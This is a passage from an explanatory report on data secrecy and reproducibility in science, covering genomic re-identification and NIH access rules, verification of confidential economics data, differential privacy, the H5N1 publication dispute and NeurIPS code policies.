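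T = (average of D) ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s)

where s is the number of markers. If D averages 0.003 and its standard deviation is 0.03, T is 0.1 × √s. With 100 markers T is 1, which about one in six people who were not in the study would reach by luck. With 10,000 markers T is 10, which luck would practically never produce. (This treats the markers as independent. Neighbouring ones are not, so the real test is somewhat weaker.)

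Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA they had mixed themselves. In every mixture of more than 40 people, it identified all the contributors and no one else, even when each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. It worked as well with 50,000 markers as with half a million. In two-person mixtures, it also flagged close relatives of the contributors, so a parent's DNA might be enough to find a child. The team's simulations suggested that the method would work on pools of 1,000 people.

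The test depends on a well-chosen reference population. If the study's patients have different ancestry from the reference group, D can move away from zero regardless of who took part. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (2009) added that Homer and colleagues had examined their statistic by simulation but had not worked out its theoretical properties. Neither limitation made it safe to assume that averages are anonymous.

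### Closing and reopening the summaries

The paper appeared on 29 August 2008. Four days earlier, NIH had taken the summary files of individual studies off its public websites. The Wellcome Trust's consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew theirs too.

In a fact sheet, NIH (2008) said it knew of nobody who had used the method against its databases. An intruder would first need a profile of at least 10,000 markers from the target, and few people outside research could obtain one. The intruder would then learn only that the target was in the study, and in which group. But if the group consists of people with a psychiatric illness, learning that the target belongs to it reveals the illness.

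NIH already had two levels of access. Anyone could download summaries, while researchers who wanted individual records had to apply to a committee and promise to protect them. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) moved the averages to the second level. It also moved odds ratios, which measure how strongly each marker is associated with the disease, because an intruder could use them similarly. The change conflicted with the policies of journals that had been requiring authors to release such summaries so that others could judge the quality of the data.

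The closure was never complete, because authors kept printing some summary results in their papers and other groups built popular public databases of them. After ten years, NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* reported no known case of anyone using summaries to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show it was possible. It concluded that open access had large benefits and posed little risk to privacy. The summaries help researchers check one study's results against another's, and NIH's *GSR update FAQs* explains that they also help doctors interpret a patient's genetic test.

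NIH announced the reopening on 1 November 2018, according to the University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018). The change took effect in May 2019. NHGRI's *Directors Report* (2019) notes that studies the submitting institution had marked as sensitive stayed closed. Such studies might involve people from an isolated area or people with a rare or stigmatised condition.

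The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because someone whose employer had quietly looked them up would probably never find out. Consumer DNA tests have also made detailed profiles much easier to obtain than they were in 2008. Still, closing the files definitely hindered research, and it probably protected few people because so many summaries were available elsewhere. Keeping only the sensitive studies closed seems better.

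Since then NIH has tightened access to individual records, largely for national security. From 25 January 2025, users of its controlled genomic data have had to attest that their computers meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Implementation Update for Data Management and Access Practices* (2024). In April, NIH (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. In September NIH issued security standards for the repositories themselves.

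That December, NIH (2025) also proposed making controlled access the default for most kinds of detailed data about people, including genomes, health records and images of faces. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and their institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement provided for it. A website that only asks users to register would not count as controlled. But the proposal listed genomic summaries among the data that "typically should not be controlled", so NIH did not intend to return to the 2008 rule.

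### Records that other people can apply for

Economists increasingly use records that they cannot publish, such as tax returns or a company's payroll. Robert Moffitt, then editor of the *American Economic Review*, estimated in *Make Research Data Public?* (Sedransk, Young and colleagues, 2010) that such studies made up about 10% of submissions to leading journals. He also reported that every author had complied with the journal's data rule, but that count excluded the difficult cases, articles that used proprietary data.

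The American Economic Association's *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance* requires, as a condition of publication, that access to the data be "nonexclusive to the authors". An author may use records that nobody can download, provided other researchers can also get access to them. A private arrangement in which a company opens its files to only one professor does not meet that condition.

Authors with confidential data normally still have to publish their code and explain how others can apply for the data. The American Economic Association's *Previous Data and Code Availability Policy*, in force from September 2020 to January 2024, also required them to preserve the data and code for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone who tried to replicate the work. When possible, they had to give a private copy of the data to the data editor or a designated third party, who could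 report whether the results reproduced.

Researchers often have no copy of the data to share, because many governments let them use the most sensitive records only inside secure research data centres. In the United States, the Census Bureau runs a network of these centres with other federal agencies, mostly at universities and regional Federal Reserve banks. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check, and then works at a terminal connected to the bureau's computers. Staff inspect every table before it leaves the centre, because a table can also reveal confidential information about a person or firm. For example, a table showing the average profit of steel firms in a county with only one steel firm reveals that firm's profit.

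An editor cannot simply ask for the files in such a case, but a third party with permission to enter the centre can rerun the analysis there. The French certification agency cascad, founded by university researchers, does this for data held by CASD, France's secure data centre.

Suppose an economist has used CASD to study the tax records of French firms. The economist asks cascad for a certificate and sends it the manuscript. The data and programs stay at CASD, which sets up a copy of the economist's workspace with the same records, code and software. CASD opens this copy to a checker from cascad, who has permission to see the records and must keep them secret. The checker runs the programs and compares the output with each table and figure in the manuscript.

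The checker then writes a report listing any differences. The report must not disclose confidential information either, since error messages and log files can contain a firm's figures. The journal receives the certificate and publishes the code and documentation with the paper. The editor never sees the tax records, and readers must apply to the centre to see them.

A third party that reruns the code on the confidential data can check more than the Cornell lab, which can check only the instructions and the code when it doesn't have the data. The editor then relies on the checker and the centre, neither of which has a stake in the result, rather than on the author alone. Mistakes in the code can still go unnoticed in a rerun, though, and few readers will be able to find them by trying a different analysis, because the data are confidential.

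### Removing details and adding noise

Publishing an altered version of the data would let many more people check the work. Deleting names is often not enough to hide people's identities, so authors may have to delete other details too. Whether they can do so depends on the paper's question. *Guidelines and Best Practices to Share Deidentified Data and Code* (Horton and Stoudt, 2024) gives the example of a file of students' test scores that also lists race, sex and class year. Authors can drop those three columns without losing anything if the paper is only about whether scores improved, but a checker needs them if it is about whether scores improved equally for different groups.

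Locations pose the same problem. PLOS requires authors to share data but accepts restrictions on the locations of fossil sites and endangered species. A paper that counts the orchids in a region can round its coordinates to the nearest ten kilometres, but a paper claiming that the orchids grow only on certain slopes cannot, because a checker would need to know which slope each plant was on.

Differential privacy is a more systematic approach. A procedure has this property if changing any one person's record barely changes the chance of any particular output. Formally,

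P(M(D1) = ω) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D2) = ω) + δ

D1 and D2 are versions of a dataset that differ in one record, M is the procedure, and ω is any output it might produce. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) mean stronger privacy. The extra allowance δ is tiny or zero.

For example, suppose 40 people in a trial say they sell drugs. If one of them had answered differently, the count would have been 39. The researchers add random noise whose average size is 1/ε and publish the result. With ε = 1, the noise is usually a person or two, and any published number is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely under one count as under the other. With ε = 0.1, that ratio falls to about 1.1, so a reader learns almost nothing about any one participant, but the noise averages 10 people, a quarter of the true count. An error of 10 would be negligible in a survey of a million people, so the noise reduces relative accuracy most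 in small studies.

In *Assessing Utility of Differential Privacy for RCTs*, Webb, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the idea could work for randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. Economists usually publish the data from such trials with little protection beyond removing names, and many participants live in poor countries where the law may protect them less. Vilhuber, the association's data editor, is a co-author.

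The comparison covered three ways of making an artificial dataset that others could analyse in place of the real one. The first counts how many participants have each combination of characteristics, adds noise to those counts, and draws artificial people from the result. The second, the hybrid method, does this only for background characteristics, then assigns treatments afresh and generates outcomes from the regression the researchers fitted to the real data. The third follows the hybrid method but also adds noise to the regression's coefficients.

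In a simulated trial of 1,000 people, all three methods were fairly accurate on average. The treatment's true effect was 5, and ordinary analysis of the unprotected data gave an estimate of 5.20. With ε = 1, the three methods' estimates averaged 5.23, 5.23 and 5.10 over 20 runs. But the third method was erratic and sometimes made its estimate look far more precise than it was.

Webb and colleagues then turned to a real trial, which had offered 947 high-risk young people in Liberia therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The original study found that only the combination reduced antisocial behaviour a year later. In a simplified version of that analysis, the estimated effects on an index of antisocial behaviour were as follows (negative numbers are improvements, and ε = 1):

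| Dataset | Therapy only | Cash only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| Noisy counts | 0.07 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.43 |
| Noisy counts and coefficients | −36.93 | 0.10 | −1.51 |

The first method almost erased the main finding. The hybrid method kept it but made it much larger. In both, cash alone also had a statistically significant harmful effect on behaviour that was not in the original. The third method's figure for therapy is absurd. Each row comes from a single artificial dataset, so another draw might look better or worse. Webb and colleagues conclude that fairly simple methods can protect published data and still support valid inference. That seems fair for the simulations, but a policymaker who had only the protected Liberian data could have drawn the wrong lesson about cash grants.

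None of the three methods strictly satisfies the definition of differential privacy either. To do so, the first would have to add noise to every possible combination of characteristics, including those that no participant has. With seven yes-or-no questions and seven measurements sorted into ten bands each, there are 2^7 × 10^7, or 1.28 billion, combinations. Webb and colleagues used only the combinations that occurred in the data, which reveals something about who took part.

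Artificial data can also hide a poorly fitting model from anyone checking a paper. The original regressions fitted the Liberian data poorly for seven of the eight outcomes. A reader could find this out from the real data or from the dataset made with noisy counts. The other two methods generate outcomes from the regression itself, so their data always fit it. Artificial data may be more useful for letting readers run the authors' code and see how it works, a more modest purpose that Horton and Stoudt mention. A third party could then confirm the actual numbers inside a secure centre.

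### Delay, unequal access and convenient secrets

Secure access is slow, and the burden is uneven. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, *Science*, 2026) describes the case of Andrew Lynn, an untenured neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. Lynn wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from a large study of American children, but because the study also included genomic data, the new security standard covered all of it. The university had no computers that met the standard, and Lynn's group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround. COGR, an association of research universities, had asked NIH for more time. According to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), NIH refused but allowed institutions to deviate from parts of the standard in some circumstances.

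Rich universities can afford such costs more easily. Distance is also an obstacle, because some archives still expect researchers to come in person, as Seibold had to do for a week at the German pension fund. Researchers in the six countries that NIH has barred cannot apply at all, regardless of their computing facilities.

Vilhuber was more hopeful in 2023, after more than 1,000 checks at the association. He argued that confidential data are compatible with reproducible research because hundreds or even thousands of researchers can get access to most of them, though arranging it is tedious. Where hardly anyone else will ever get access, a journal's own check at least provides some evidence that the results reproduce. This is a good answer to the claim that confidential data cannot be checked. But a critic who could apply for access will seldom spend months doing so over one doubtful table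 in one paper, so the check before publication may be the only one the paper ever gets.

Authors have a reason to claim confidentiality when they don't need to, because a paper whose data nobody can download is harder for critics to challenge, and its author keeps a lead over rivals. Horton and Stoudt's journal makes such claims harder to abuse. Authors who want a waiver must explain to the editor why they can't share even a file without names, and provide the ethics protocol and a codebook describing the variables. The editor can then judge whether the promise made to participants rules out sharing.

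The owners of data may have an interest in secrecy too. In Sedransk and colleagues' article, Edward Ungvarsky, who defended people facing the death penalty in Virginia, complained that American police forces resisted letting scholars study their DNA databases. Prosecutors tell juries that the chance of a stranger matching a DNA sample is one in trillions or less, and a large database could test the assumptions behind such figures. The federal one then held over seven million profiles, which makes about

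7 million × 7 million ÷ 2 ≈ 24.5 trillion

pairs. If a match between two strangers has a chance of one in 24 trillion, the database should contain about one matching pair. If it contained many more, and relatives or duplicate entries did not explain them, the figures given to juries would be wrong. Ungvarsky was hardly neutral, and the people in the database do have a claim to privacy. But a researcher could count matching pairs inside a secure centre without learning a single name, so privacy alone does not justify refusing the check.

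## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers: a proposal to withhold methods

In 2011 two groups of virologists submitted papers, one to *Science* and one to *Nature*, on how they had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The danger lay in the methods, so keeping the data in a secure data centre would not have made the papers safe to publish.

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. It spreads easily among birds, but nearly all the people who caught it had handled infected poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, and NIH paid several groups to find out. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison,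 and Ron Fouchier led another at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. The two groups worked separately, used different methods, and both concluded that it could.

Kawaoka's altered virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus sounded much worse. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier announced the result at an influenza conference before publishing it, and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

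### What editors had agreed in 2003

The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals had already issued a joint statement on publication and security in February 2003, while the US government was considering its own rules. They promised to keep publishing papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but accepted that an editor might occasionally decide that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits. In that case, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it.

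Those two commitments conflict when the harmful part of a paper is its method. The statement left each editor to decide what to do, and few editors know much about weapons.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts in biology, security and law, advises the US government on dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and concluded that the authors should publish them openly.

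### The advice to leave out the methods

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed both H5N1 papers. The Congressional Research Service found that NIH, which had funded the research, did not realise the results were dual-use until the authors submitted them for publication. By then both groups had made their viruses, so the board could advise only on what information to release.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended, unanimously according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also recommended that the authors explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions more fully. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* announced on 20 December 2011 that the US health department had agreed and passed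 the advice to the authors and editors.

Authors normally have to include enough detail for others to repeat their experiments. The board wanted this detail removed because it would let others repeat the work. Readers would have learned that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but would not have had the methods they needed to check the result.

The government could not force the journals to comply. The health department had earlier tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper. This time the editors were willing to consider cuts. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that they would do so only if influenza researchers and the laboratories that track the virus had a way to see the full papers. NIH promised to set one up. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the work, said that scientists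 with suitable credentials and a legitimate purpose would get the details, which the government would not treat as classified.

### Why the plan for restricted access failed

Export law was one obstacle to sharing the methods only with approved readers. The United States controls the export of technical information about dangerous pathogens but exempts "fundamental research", the kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, government-funded research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A methods section with restricted circulation might lose it too. Sending it to a laboratory in Vietnam could then require a licence. Showing it to a Vietnamese scientist in Wisconsin could also require one, because the law treats sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the country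 as an export.

Fouchier had a similar problem in the Netherlands, where the government required an export licence before the revised manuscript could go to *Science*. It granted one in April 2012.

Nobody had agreed on who should receive the full papers, either. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating among poultry were among those with the most immediate use for them, and many of these countries had supplied virus samples to researchers abroad. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries provide samples and in return share in the benefits of the research. A country that had sent samples might stop doing so if the United States left it off a list of approved readers.

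Finally, the system needed someone to vet applicants, send out the papers and deal with leaks. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to do this. NIH already had committees that approved researchers for access to genetic records, but the new system would have had to start within months and serve laboratories and health ministries around the world. When the board asked about progress in March 2012, officials said they were still looking for a workable method.

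These were practical failures, and a government that had prepared for such a case might have avoided some of them. But even a well-run system would have faced a difficult trade-off, because sending the methods to more laboratories would have made them more useful for tracking the virus but also increased the chance that somebody would leak them.

### The reversal

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and public health officials from 11 countries recommended publishing both papers in full. They thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and they also wanted a campaign to explain the research to the public. Most of them were better able to judge how the results would help in a pandemic than how an attacker might use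 them.

The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and cleared up some misunderstandings. One clarification was that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. NIH asked the authors to revise their papers accordingly. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it heard new findings about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

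This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after further scientific revisions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out where the two sides disagreed:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the virus did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it did spread through the air and seemed about as lethal as natural H5N1 |
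| Would the results improve surveillance? | Probably, by showing which mutations to look for | Not soon, and natural viruses might evolve differently |
| Would withholding them have costs of its own? | Yes, it could damage international cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive soon |

The majority said that Fouchier's paper should leave out information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between mammals through the air, but they didn't think the revised paper contained any. The board had therefore not decided that dangerous methods should always be public.

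It is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed members' minds and how much they were giving up on a plan that could not work. Berns stressed the second reason, saying that "they couldn't make redaction work". The board's own findings listed several considerations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it never said how much weight each one had. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, complained that NIH had slanted the agenda and was putting off the difficult policy questions. NIH rejected this, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, and replied that it had sent members a draft agenda and could find no comments from Osterholm. (CIDRAP is the centre that Osterholm directs.)

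*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favoured full publication. Its editors then decided that they would no longer consider cutting key details from a paper or showing them only to selected readers, though they could still reject a paper outright.

### Surveillance, misuse and accidents

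The main argument for publishing was that the results could give early warning of a pandemic. Each of the genetic changes that Fouchier's group found sufficient had already turned up in natural H5N1 viruses, though not all together. Laboratories that knew what to look for could raise the alarm if the changes began to accumulate in one strain. Health officials could also use the results to decide which vaccines to stockpile.

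Sceptics replied that surveillance was too slow and patchy to catch such a strain before it spread, and that a list of known mutations might distract laboratories from other dangerous ones. Kawaoka partly agreed, and suggested watching for the traits that mutations produce rather than for particular mutations.

Publication would also let other scientists check the claims. This mattered because the first accounts of Fouchier's virus had made it sound deadlier than the ferret data showed. Experts corrected that impression in a closed meeting, so such a mistake can be caught without full publication. But they could do so only because they saw unpublished data, and readers of a paper without methods or detailed results would have had much less evidence to check.

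The case for withholding the methods was that publishing them could help someone make a weapon, because people without the skill to devise the experiments might be able to repeat them. The Congressional Research Service thought that repeating them would still take further knowledge and skill, and the board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. If so, a capable virologist might have learned a good deal just from hearing that the experiments had worked, which people would still know if the methods were removed. Removing them would have made more difference to moderately skilled people, but nobody knew how many of those people wanted to cause a pandemic.

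Experts also disagreed about how bad a pandemic would be. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives the count at the start of 2012 as 577 confirmed cases and 340 deaths, a fatality rate of

340 ÷ 577 ≈ 59%

The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high, because doctors mostly tested people who were ill enough to go to hospital. If they had missed nine mild infections for every confirmed one, the rate would be about 6%. Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys had found far too few missed infections to lower the rate that much, and defended a range of 30–80%. Even 6% is more than double a common estimate for the 1918 pandemic, which makes the dispute less important. Nobody knew whether an altered virus would be as lethal in people as the natural one.

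The board also worried about accidents, though less than about deliberate misuse. An altered virus could escape from the laboratory that made it, and a published method might lead more laboratories to make one. Withholding the methods addresses only the second risk, because the original laboratories keep their viruses either way.

The later record gives some support to both sides. No one is publicly known to have misused either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but the minority had argued only that the paper made misuse possible, and misuse can be a serious risk even if it is very unlikely in any given year. Laboratories do now compare new H5N1 samples with lists of mutations that help the virus adapt to mammals, so the promised benefit was real. The doubts about surveillance were also well founded, since H5N1 had probably been spreading among dairy cattle for months when American officials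 announced the infections in March 2024.

The warning about accidents has more evidence behind it than the others. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. That October, after this and other lapses, the government paused funding for new experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's until the end of 2017. Overall, the record supports deciding in advance which experiments to allow more than it supports cutting details from finished papers.

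### A toxin sequence withheld until a treatment worked

The board still saw withholding details as an option. Its November 2012 report described four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting a paper, and suggested that they could apply to other pathogens. The four were that the work would create a virus that could do substantial harm, that the harm could come soon, that countermeasures would be lacking or inadequate, and that misusing the paper would take little extra information or rare expertise. One very serious risk could be enough. Where countermeasures were lacking, the board suggested delaying publication until they were ready.

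Something similar happened the next year. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick baby. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their findings but, after consultation with government agencies, left out the toxin's genetic sequence. The researchers planned to release it once there was an effective treatment.

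This was much easier to arrange than the plan for the flu papers, because the authors held back one well-defined item and nobody had to run an international system for sharing it. The delay also had a clear end condition, since it was to last as long as the danger did, whereas crystallographers had set hold periods of fixed length.

But the secrecy made it harder for others to check whether the danger was real. That claim was the reason for the secrecy and the one that most needed independent testing, and outsiders could not test it from the published papers alone. Scientists at the CDC reported in 2015 that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. That left no good reason to withhold the sequence, which is now public. Withholding it was a reasonable precaution given what the researchers knew in 2013, and it did little harm.

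### From reviewing papers to banning experiments

Since 2012, the US government has tried to settle such questions before anyone does the experiment. The first new rule came out in the same week as the board's second vote and required federal agencies to check the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. NIH checked 785 projects and found ten that raised concern, seven of them on influenza.

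A 2014 policy gave universities some of the responsibility for oversight. In 2017 the government added a pre-funding review of research likely to create viruses that could cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined and broadened these rules, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR had warned its member universities that they would have to prepare quickly.

On 5 May, the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the policy's replacement. It targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else until a new policy was in place. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but it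 took more than 14 months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category can go ahead only if a new independent review body finds that it does not meet the definition and recommends it, normally within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

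The definition used to depend on a list of pathogens. It now covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it infects. The 2011 experiments were designed to do both, so a similar proposal would almost certainly be ineligible for federal money today.

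The policy contains much less about publication. It suggests, but does not require, that journals "should consider" special procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work, and that editors could review these papers more strictly than usual. Federally funded researchers may have to warn a journal before submitting a paper, if their plan for limiting risks requires it. An editor who receives a dangerous paper from a privately funded or foreign laboratory has little more official guidance than in 2011. The policy also does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern.

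Microbiologists objected to the ban's scope. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would weaken the country's ability to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and one of the society's officers argued for spending on safer laboratories instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would leave researchers less sure of what the government would fund.

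Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still advising researchers, in its list of regulatory changes, to watch for NIH's guidance. The projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

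## NeurIPS: code policies and checklists in machine learning

In 2018, Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo reported that only 6% of 400 algorithms presented at top AI conferences came with code. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues say researchers don't release code because the pressure to publish quickly leaves little time to tidy it up, and because they worry about intellectual property.

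In 2019 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading conferences, set out to change this. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, so NeurIPS had much the same power over authors as a top journal has in other sciences.

### Why the results are hard to check

A typical machine learning paper describes a new method, trains a model with it on one set of examples, tests the model on another set, and reports a higher score than earlier methods got. This work is often hard to repeat, even though all of it happens on computers.

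One reason results can be hard to reproduce is chance. Training begins from random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed, and some seeds produce better models than others. Suppose a method's accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. A researcher who trains ten models with different seeds and reports only the best will on average report about 81.5%. Someone who repeats the work once will probably get less, and readers could easily mistake the extra 1.5 points for an improvement over a rival method.

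Tuning has a similar effect. Training a model involves many settings, such as how strongly it adjusts after each batch of examples, and researchers may search harder for good settings for their own method than for the older one they compare it with. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which new methods were often no better than older ones after a more thorough search for good settings.

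Some experiments also need more computing power than a checker has access to, and others use data that the authors cannot share. Semmelrock and colleagues mention a review of 257 machine learning papers on medical scans, of which only 16 shared their data or used public datasets.

The last problem, leakage, happens when a model is trained on information it should not have, often from the test examples. The model then scores higher than it would on new cases, and rerunning the code only reproduces the inflated score.

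### The 2019 programme

The programme, which Joelle Pineau helped lead, consisted of a code policy, a reproduction challenge and a checklist. Under the code policy, NeurIPS "expected" but did not require code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors had until the final version to supply it, so NeurIPS did not expect reviewers to use it in judging the work.

Some researchers objected even to this mild rule because their data was confidential or their software belonged to their employer. The organisers suggested that authors with confidential data add results on a public dataset. Other researchers objected that hardly anyone could afford to repeat the largest experiments. Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and BERT, a language model, within months. But those were two of the best-known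 systems in the field, and few papers attract that kind of effort.

The share of papers with code rose quickly. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had introduced its own policy the same year:

| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
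| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, made a separate count by searching for links to code. They found code for 27.6% of NeurIPS papers in 2016 and for more than 60% from 2019 onward, with a jump of 20.6 percentage points between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 figure was therefore around 40%, which means the share had grown by roughly six points a year before the jump. Zhou and colleagues credit the programme, and the timing supports them, though ICML's high figure suggests that habits were changing across the field. At the leading robotics and control conferences, which did not ask for code, at most about 5% of papers had code in 2021. Those fields depend more on hardware or theory, so the contrast is only weak evidence for the policy.

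Most reviewers who had code did not open it. At the end of the review period, reviewers said 5,298 times that authors had provided code. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). But reviewers without code said 3,881 times that they wished they had it. Papers with code also got higher scores, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to share code.

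In the reproduction challenge, volunteers chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce their results. They signed up for 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and the organisers reviewed 84 reports. Many participants were students doing a course project. Pineau and colleagues gave no overall success rate, because most reports were too detailed and mixed for a single score.

The checklist was the only compulsory part. Authors had to answer questions about their methods, data and statistics at submission and again with the final version. For 36% of submissions, they said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% probably did have results that varied by chance.

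About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Nobody systematically checked whether the answers were true, but reviewers could check whether authors had submitted code. Where authors said they had, at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 71.5% of the papers. Some reviewers may have missed a link, but a journal that relied on such answers would overestimate how much authors share. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

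### What NeurIPS borrowed and what it left out

The NeurIPS checklist drew heavily on one that *Nature* used for life-science papers, and the code policy followed those of journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Database researchers had already been running reproducibility checks at their own conference since 2008.

NeurIPS had looser requirements than some journals and did not make authors deposit their code in a named archive, whereas crystallographers must deposit their structures in one. Many authors instead link to GitHub, a commercial site where they can later change or delete the files. Researchers found much of this code through Papers with Code, a free index that also recorded benchmark results and disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that some of the index's contents are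 not fully recoverable.

NeurIPS also has no equivalent of the economists' data editors, and nobody reruns the work before accepting a paper. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology’s reproducibility crisis*, praised the field's checklists but noted that their requirements were never binding, whereas some psychology journals reject papers that fall short.

Checking every accepted paper would have been a large job, though perhaps not an impossible one. NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019. At the six hours of staff time that political scientists' checks take, that makes

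1,420 papers × 6 hours ≈ 8,500 hours

or about five people working full time for a year. But the conference would have had only a few weeks between accepting the papers and publishing them, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training the models again. Six hours is also far too low for many machine learning papers, as two researchers at Princeton University discovered.

### A journal issue that tried to verify everything

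The sociologist Matthew Salganik had helped run the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how children's lives would turn out. Participants received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering each child's first nine years. They used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many used machine learning. The sociology journal *Socius* then devoted a special issue to the results, and its editors decided to rerun the code behind every paper.

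*Successes and struggles with computational reproducibility* describes Liu and Salganik's attempt to reproduce the results of 14 manuscripts. All of them used the same dataset, so access to data was not a problem. For each manuscript, Liu and Salganik tried to recreate the original software on rented computers, ran the code, and compared the output with the predictions, figures and tables. At first they could approximately reproduce only two of the 14. The journal accepted 12, and 13 months after the first deadline they had fully reproduced seven of those. They ran out of time on the other five and did not show that any of them was wrong.

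Papers that used ordinary social science methods gave them much less trouble than those that used machine learning, partly because the latter depended on more pieces of software. If each software package installs correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of n packages fails is

1 − p^n

With p = 0.99, the chance of a failure is about 12% for 13 packages and 58% for 87, the number that one of the papers needed.

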